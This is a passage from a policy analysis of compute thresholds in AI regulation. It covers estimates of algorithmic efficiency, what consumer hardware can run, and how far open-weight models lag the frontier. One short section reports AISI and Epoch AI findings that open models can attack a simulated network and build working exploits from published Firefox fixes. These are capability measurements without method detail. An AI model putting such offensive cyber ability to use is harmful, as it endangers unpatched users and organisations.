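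Adjusting a threshold to track ability and adjusting it to track spending soon give very different results. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP when a run of that size costs $7 million. Over the next year, chips deliver 49 percent more computing per dollar, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability (a round number for illustration). The regulator must lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep covering the same ability, and a run of that size costs only $2.3 million. If the regulator instead wants to cover only developers who spend at least $7 million, it must raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model as good as one that needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier. The two thresholds differ by a factor of three after one year and, at these rates, by a factor of more than 200 after five.

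Better algorithms support both sides of the argument, since they also make training affordable for more people. Heim and Koessler call the result a possible "regulatory dilemma". They add that a threshold needs to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve. Society may get better at coping with a given ability, for instance if defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can break into it. Regulators may also learn that models they once feared are fairly harmless, and raise the threshold. The Act's instructions to the Commission mention neither possibility.

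When a regulator raises a threshold because chips are cheaper, it accepts more risk in exchange for less work, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Supporters of raising thresholds rarely mention this. If the concern is that small developers can't afford to comply, California's approach seems better suited, because a legislature can lighten the duties for small developers and leave the threshold where it is. The higher EU threshold that France and Germany requested would release large and small developers alike from the duties.

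### Fixed, scheduled, relative and self-adjusting thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at one number until somebody amends it. The EU's threshold was half of GPT-4's estimated training compute when that model was at the frontier. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold will be 1/250 of the largest run after three years. A fixed number lets developers know in advance whether the law will cover a model, which helps a lot when they are planning a year-long project, but the law gradually covers models far behind the frontier.

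Legislators could write future changes to the threshold into the law in advance. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ in 2024 and doubled every year would reach 4 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.6 × 10²⁶ in 2028. None of the laws described here does this. A schedule would give developers the same certainty as a fixed number, and the regulator would not need to win a political argument for each change. But the schedule would be a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong. The officials who raised the supercomputer limit in 2002 relied on a forecast of servers that hardly any company made, and a doubling rate fixed in law for ten years could be wrong by much more.

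A relative threshold depends on the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and it would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ as soon as someone trained a model with ten times as much compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the regulator would need reliable figures for the largest run, which developers often keep secret. If one company trained an enormous model, its competitors' models would also lose oversight, even though they would be as dangerous as before.

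Self-adjusting thresholds follow a measure such as the price of compute or the best published model. A threshold set at $100 million of compute would have risen from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations between 2024 and 2026, as in the calculation for SB 1047. To make the threshold fall as algorithms improve, a regulator could define it in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with an earlier year's methods. If methods become twice as efficient, a limit of 10²⁵ in effective compute falls to 5 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise against using this measure in regulation for now. Researchers don't agree on which performance test to base it on, and a developer can calculate it only after training the model, which is after the best time for a first check.

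Relative thresholds and cost limits restrict how many models or developers are covered, while thresholds based on effective compute keep the covered level of ability constant. No formula can do both, so the choice depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable models of the day or from any model above a fixed level of ability. If it comes from any model above a fixed level, a threshold that rises automatically will miss more of the dangerous models every year.

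### How many models will cross the lines

By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens more within months. These figures are roughly in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. For a threshold of 10²⁶, they forecast 45 to 148 models by then, and they expect the number of models added to grow each year.

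The forecast for a relative threshold is very different. If a law covered only models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, about 14 to 16 new models a year would fall under it from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend. A regulator with a fixed budget could plan for that. The comparison is the best evidence that the number of covered models grows because the threshold stays fixed while the industry grows, rather than because many new developers are reaching the frontier.

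A count of models somewhat overstates the burden, because one company often trains several and can reuse much of its safety work. It also doesn't show how many of the models are dangerous.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security projected earlier, in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), that the largest training runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that private companies could pay for this without government help. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, or growth of about fourfold a year. At that pace, the thousandfold increase would arrive in early 2028, near the early end of Scharre's range. This comparison uses outside estimates for two models, so it can't show much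 more than that the projection is on course.

Scharre also projected that the cost of training a model with any given ability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost $100,000, which a great many people could afford. Chip performance per dollar, improving at 49 percent a year, would account for only a factor of about seven over that time. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 140, or about 2.7 per year.

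### What the FLOP count leaves out

The EU Act adds up the compute used before a model's release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. In 2024 they found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 percent. That advice is now out of date because developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. xAI said that for Grok 4 it used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the main run. California's law counts this compute, and leaving it out would have roughly halved Grok 4's total.

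None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to reason through problems after release. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much of this inference compute improves performance about as much as using five times as much training compute. A model trained on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained on 10²⁶ when a user runs it with ten times the inference compute. It would still fall outside California's law, and regulators could not have known in advance how long users would let it run.

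Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold at about a tenth of the level the regulator would otherwise choose, as a safety margin for improvements made after the main training run. They expected these improvements to remain limited and not to let a model skip several generations. They wrote this shortly before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. A tenfold margin would cover the example above, but it would not cover much larger increases in inference compute. Another drawback is that the lower threshold brings in many more developers.

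Distillation leaves another gap. Harned describes a company that trains a large "teacher" model on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, never offers it in Europe, and uses it to train a nearly as capable "student" on less than that amount. The Act counts the compute used to produce training data, which would include generating the teacher's answers but may not include training the teacher itself. The Commission could still designate the student based on its abilities. Harned also cites an experiment in which researchers combined six open models, each trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on a test of how well models follow instructions. It is unclear how a law that counts each model's FLOP separately would treat such a combination.

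### A poor proxy, used as a first filter

These gaps support Hooker's objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute with better data, fine-tuning or longer reasoning, so two models with equal compute totals may differ greatly in what they can do. If governments do use compute, Hooker recommends a threshold that moves with the field, for example by covering a fixed top percentage of models, alongside other measures of risk.

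Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, but think a threshold should only pick out models for a closer look, and that test results should then decide what safeguards a developer needs. Compute suits that first step better than the alternatives because it is known in advance. A regulator can test a model's abilities only after it has been trained, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a developer can make a model do badly on purpose.

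Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can leave the stricter regime by showing that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk. This approach works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter triggers no further review of them. The EU's power to designate smaller models is meant for these cases, but the Commission first has to notice them. California's SB 53 includes no such power.

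How much the crudeness of a compute threshold matters also depends on what the law requires above it. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers should need government permission before training any model above a large compute threshold, and again before releasing it. It lists five main challenges for the scheme, one of which is that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. Waiting for permission could delay a harmless model by months, so if better chips and methods make the threshold a worse measure of risk, it would do far more damage under this scheme than under a duty to notify.

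## Experiments and estimates on algorithmic efficiency

Better training methods weaken a compute threshold much faster than cheaper chips do. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year, while the speed of a single AI chip grows by a factor of only about 1.4. The estimates vary widely partly because researchers are measuring different things. Experiments with small models show slower progress than any of these estimates.

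### Measuring the fall in compute

Researchers express an algorithmic improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model needs *C* operations to reach a certain score with the old method and *C* ÷ *f* with the new one, the gain is *f*. A gain of 3 a year means developers can reach the same score with a third of the compute they needed a year earlier.

To estimate the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a researcher can pick a score, find the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and draw a line through those models. This takes few assumptions, but each line usually runs through only a handful of models. A researcher can instead fit one formula to all the models, with performance depending on compute and date. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the formula is.

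The best-known estimate, a threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. In reality methods differ, and if the developers with better methods also have the most compute, the formula can't easily separate the two effects. Ho's later survey of the field, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, mentions a critic's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. It also gives a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year,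 based on updated data.

The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text. A newer estimate uses the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and chose the values that best fitted

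score = σ(*s* × (*A* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues then related ability to training compute *F*:

*A* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so

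yearly gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of 6 therefore depends heavily on twelve Llama models. Because *k* appears in an exponent, small differences in *k* change the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9.

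Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is higher still. For each level of a combined test score, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold on an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, Epoch AI reports. One line fell 30,000-fold a year, which shows how badly a few unusual models can distort this method.

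Scher measured how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which Scher counted as progress, while Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models. Scher's measure is more relevant to a regulator worried about a fixed dangerous ability, because a malicious developer can use any available help. But it probably exaggerates the real gain in efficiency, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and newer models often reason for longer before answering, which takes compute that the training total leaves out.

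Other evidence points to the lower end of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its much older GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's survey converts this improvement to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Ho's best guess in the survey is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Anything from 2 to 20 seems defensible, so a schedule of legal thresholds should not rely on any one of these figures alone.

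### What small experiments find

An experiment can isolate one improvement by training two models that differ in nothing else. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues did this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), using nanoGPT, a public program for training small language models. They trained each version for 50,000 steps on the same text, at two sizes, and counted how many steps each modified version needed to match the unmodified model's final error. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

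| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode each word's position. Both techniques helped the smaller and the larger model. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model runs, and sparse attention skips some of the comparisons between words. These two made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one.

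Sanderson and colleagues conclude that some improvements work at every scale while others need a lot of compute, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The combined gain from the changes that supposedly work at every scale fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, and the changes that supposedly need scale never beat the unmodified model. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also doubtful, because the model with sparse attention finished with a lower error than the unmodified model, which should give a gain of at least 1. The large gains that Sanderson and colleagues attribute to scale, such as 20 to 50 times for the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), come from earlier papers.

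Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide better evidence for the effect of scale. They tried to account for the 2024 study's total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The changes they tested in small models produced a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding improvements from other papers brought the total to less than 100-fold. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved.

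Extending these curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers with little compute gained much less from both. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

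Their work also shows that the measured yearly rate of progress depends on the starting point. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to gain 63 percent a year. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so it shows no yearly gain. The runs in the series get larger while the methods stay the same, so a study that starts from an old design will count this growth in size as progress in algorithms.

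Neither experiment tested better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explains most of the measured efficiency gains, and Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. The ones they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although their separate gains multiplied to 21.7.

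### From small runs to the frontier

The largest runs by Patel and Han used about fifty million times less compute than the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in its slope would produce a large error in the result. Their figure of 3,360 is a plausible reconstruction of the past, but it was not measured on large models.

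Small runs also fail to measure work that is only useful at a large scale. Training can break down when a developer uses a very large model or thousands of chips, and much research goes into preventing this. Patel and Han point out that this research makes larger runs possible but doesn't necessarily save any operations in small ones. They also suspect that carefully filtered text helps a large model less, because it has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Small experiments may therefore underestimate progress in model design and overestimate progress in data.

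All these experiments cover only pretraining, but many of the recent gains come from reinforcement learning. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because models this small would fail harder ones. Such tests can't measure an ability like writing a large program, so the experiments don't show how much compute a better method would save in reaching it.

### Inventing a method on eight chips

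A method that helps only in large training runs may take little compute to invent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half if the cap had instead been the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

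The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on eight chips from 2016. One RTX 5090 could perform that many operations in about six days. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

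*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the nanoGPT experiments, which Josephson worked on. It argues that the biggest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, so limits on hardware would slow such advances. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Someone with eight chips could have invented the Transformer without being able to find out how much it would help a model the size of GPT-4.

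Barnett's figures could understate the compute needed to develop new methods under a cap, because they omit unpublished failures, or overstate it, because researchers under a cap would probably waste less. The compute used to develop new methods is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips are getting cheaper. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so estimates based on past innovations may overstate what small laboratories will be able to do.

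### The cost of training GPT-2

GPT-2 is a good fixed target because anyone can train a model to match it. In 2019 OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which would have cost about $43,000 to rent. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on average across 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

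Other programmers joined in, and a week later the public ranking for Karpathy's program, nanochat, showed a time of 2.76 hours. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental price.

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not divide it among them. Epoch AI's long price series allows a rough division. If computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 to 2.5 years, hardware became 7 to 10 times cheaper over the seven years. Software, algorithms and data together then contributed a factor of about 60 to 85, or 1.8 to 1.9 a year. This annual rate is close to what the small experiments found and well below 3, which fits the idea that small models have gained less from better methods than large models have.

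Some of that factor came from doing the same number of operations in less time. A developer can do this by keeping chips busier or using less precise arithmetic, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out. In the nanoGPT experiments, FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without reducing the FLOP it needed. This kind of progress makes training cheaper, as a faster chip would, but a training threshold set in FLOP doesn't account for it.

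GPT-2 is now within reach of a home computer. An H100 is about five times as fast as an RTX 5090 in 16-bit arithmetic, so one card would need about 40 times as long as eight H100s: five days for Karpathy's run in January. A model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes during training, which fits in the card's 32. (The estimate assumes that the card stays as busy as the H100s did.)

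### One gaming card with better algorithms

With faster hardware alone, a single gaming card would need about 26 years of progress before it could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Better algorithms bring forward a different date, when one card could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. The card has to close a gap of about 4,000. If its speed grows 1.37-fold a year and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

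years = ln(4,000) ÷ ln(1.37 × *g*)

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*g*) | Where the rate comes from | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Faster hardware alone | 26 |
| 1.09 | Only the gains that don't depend on scale, 2012 to 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues, as a yearly rate by Tadepalli) | 21 |
| 1.57 | Small experiments with recipes and data (Patel and Han) | 11 |
| 3 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 (the 2024 study) | 6 |
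| 6 | Capabilities index (Ho and colleagues) | 4 |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's survey | 3 |
| 60 | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 (Scher's weighted average) | 2 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it supplies about nine of the twelve doublings the card needs, so the exact pace of hardware improvement hardly matters. Using eight cards would shorten the wait by only another year and a half. When a single card catches up, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year, roughly 1/600 of the EU's threshold. Its owner would have a model as capable as those the law now presumes to carry systemic risk, but the model's training compute would be too low to bring it under the rules.

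The short waits in the table are probably too short because of memory limits, even though better algorithms reduce the memory needed. By the usual rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, a run of 1.6 × 10²² FLOP suits a model with about 12 billion parameters, compared with 290 billion for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the smaller model would take about 185 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.6 terabytes. A gaming card six years from now might still have only a quarter to a half of the 185 gigabytes, so its owner would have to move parts of the model in and out of the card's memory, which would slow training.

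Some of the methods behind the measured gains need far more memory than this. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its many parameters for each word, which saves operations, but all of them still have to be stored. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this kind, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, about an eleventh of what Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took on somewhat better chips. But its 671 billion parameters would fill the memory of 21 RTX 5090s, even at one byte each.

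The calculation also assumes that improvements will continue at the same pace. A developer who already uses a Transformer can't gain again by switching from LSTMs, and that one change may account for much of the past rate. If future improvements also mainly help larger models trained on larger clusters, the owner of one card will benefit less than the yearly rates suggest.

Home users can get only some of the better training data. The text collections that Patel and Han tested are public, so anyone can train on them. But leading developers also spend billions of dollars on material they don't publish, including reinforcement learning tasks, according to Epoch AI. A rate of efficiency improvement measured on those developers' models therefore includes gains that home users can't copy.

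A home user may get around this by training on the answers of a stronger model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities while using 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The saving looks so large because it leaves out the teacher's training, which has to happen first. The company that owns a closed model can also refuse access to anyone who seems to be copying it. Home users don't need to copy an open-weight model this way if their hardware can run it.

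## What ordinary machines can already run and train

People can run models at home that their computers could never have trained. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. An RTX 5090 gaming card would need more than 600 years to do that training, but a compressed version of the model uses just a quarter of the card's memory.

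### Frontier performance on one gaming card

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, August 2025) compares the best open-weight models that fit on Nvidia's top gaming card with the best models of any kind.

To decide which models fit, they added up what the card has to hold:

memory used = parameters + cache + overhead

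The cache stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and the overhead is memory for other software. Users usually compress the parameters to about four bits each, which averages 0.54 bytes with some extra data included. Somala and Emberson allowed 6.6 gigabytes for the cache, enough for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 2 gigabytes for overhead. That left room for about 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090.

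They then drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |

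These four results are not independent, because the combined index includes the first two tests. But individual models show much the same delay. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 1,275 points on LM Arena. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B, which fits on an RTX 4090, scored 36 percent and 1,286 points. So by June 2024, one gaming card could run a model that matched GPT-4 on these two measures.

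Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, because LM Arena has no fixed list of questions to prepare for. However, developers can also tune a model to please LM Arena's voters.

The size limit is also too high for models that reason at length. Their answers average as many as 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 15 gigabytes. By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, the study left out ways of running models that don't fit in the card's memory, which would shorten the lag a little but reduce speed or quality.

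### Distilling large models into small ones

Small models improved so quickly partly because developers trained them on the answers of larger ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which is far too large for a gaming card, along with several small models it had trained on R1's output. One of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's own version scored 47 percent on GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek's scored 62 percent.

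Four months later, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 61 percent, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model of September 2024. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 4.4 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop can hold it.

DeepSeek still had to train R1 in a data centre, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but anyone who downloads the small model gets some of the benefit.

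### Single-card models in 2026

Newer figures suggest that the lag is still around a year. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an RTX 5090. The model scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 scores 141.6 and its o3 of April 2025 scores 147.3, so the small model was roughly ten to thirteen months behind. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, and one model can't establish a trend.

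On harder tests, models that fit on a gaming card score far below the leading closed model. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October so that 60 percent of it relies on private questions or withheld answers. Two models that fit on a gaming card each scored 20 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The leading closed model scored 58. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a smaller model that could run on many ordinary gaming cards, scored 11, Artificial Analysis reported in December.

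| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 8 gigabytes | 11 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 15 gigabytes | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 18 gigabytes | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 300 gigabytes | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | Runs only on company servers | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Runs only on company servers | 58 |

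Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The new tests are harder for every model, so the drop to 20 doesn't prove that Alibaba tuned the model to the old ones. But when Artificial Analysis changed the tests, the gap between the best open-weight model of any size and the leader also grew from 3 points to 12. Tuning may explain part of that increase, but harder tests may also separate strong models better.

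### Better models on the same laptop

Improvements in the AI people can run at home have depended little on new hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run at a usable speed on Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best such model's score on one fixed version of the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth grew by about half, which made models run faster but did not make room for bigger ones.

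Mixture-of-experts designs and stronger compression account for much of the improvement. A laptop has to read every active parameter from memory for each token it produces, so a conventional model with 70 billion parameters was limited to about 8 to 12 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so it ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second. Users also found ways to compress models further. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, fits in 81 gigabytes because most of its parameters take up about two bits each.

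The article calls this progress a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 on the index isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The scores also come from uncompressed models on servers, and a four-bit copy typically loses one to three points and a two-bit copy somewhat more. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that people could keep doing more with consumer hardware even if its speed were frozen, as long as companies keep publishing better models.

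Some developers are trying to run models much larger than a computer's memory would normally allow. Edge0 (2026), the developer of a model with 145 billion parameters, reports that it runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens per second while using at most 29 gigabytes of memory. Fitting the whole model in that much memory would leave 1.6 bits per parameter, so Edge0 must either compress it very heavily or keep part of it outside memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory, but slowly. That may be good enough for someone who wants a few answers, but it is poorly suited to long tasks that need hundreds of thousands of tokens.

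### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that fit on a gaming card. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models overall lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025. They scored 8 points lower on average, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

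The four-month estimate depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one as soon as the closed model is no longer significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag grows to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

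*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months across eight private tests and by 4 to 6 months across nine public ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers of open models work harder to improve their public scores. But the paper also points out that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

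*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent comparison of open-weight and closed models, using a scale designed to track models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model now scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag varies widely between releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

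Companies with closed models may have more capable ones that they haven't released, so these figures compare open models only with closed models the public can use. That is the right comparison for a regulator if the danger comes from misuse of available models, since people outside a company can't misuse a model that only its staff can access.

### Cyber abilities

Open-weight models can lag the frontier by more or less in the abilities that regulators worry about than a general score suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

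On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also let models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what they could do to a well-protected company.

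Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which led open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so the lag had not necessarily grown since July. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

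AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the most capable closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four to seven months is enough to fix a known flaw in a browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

### Open doesn't mean it runs at home

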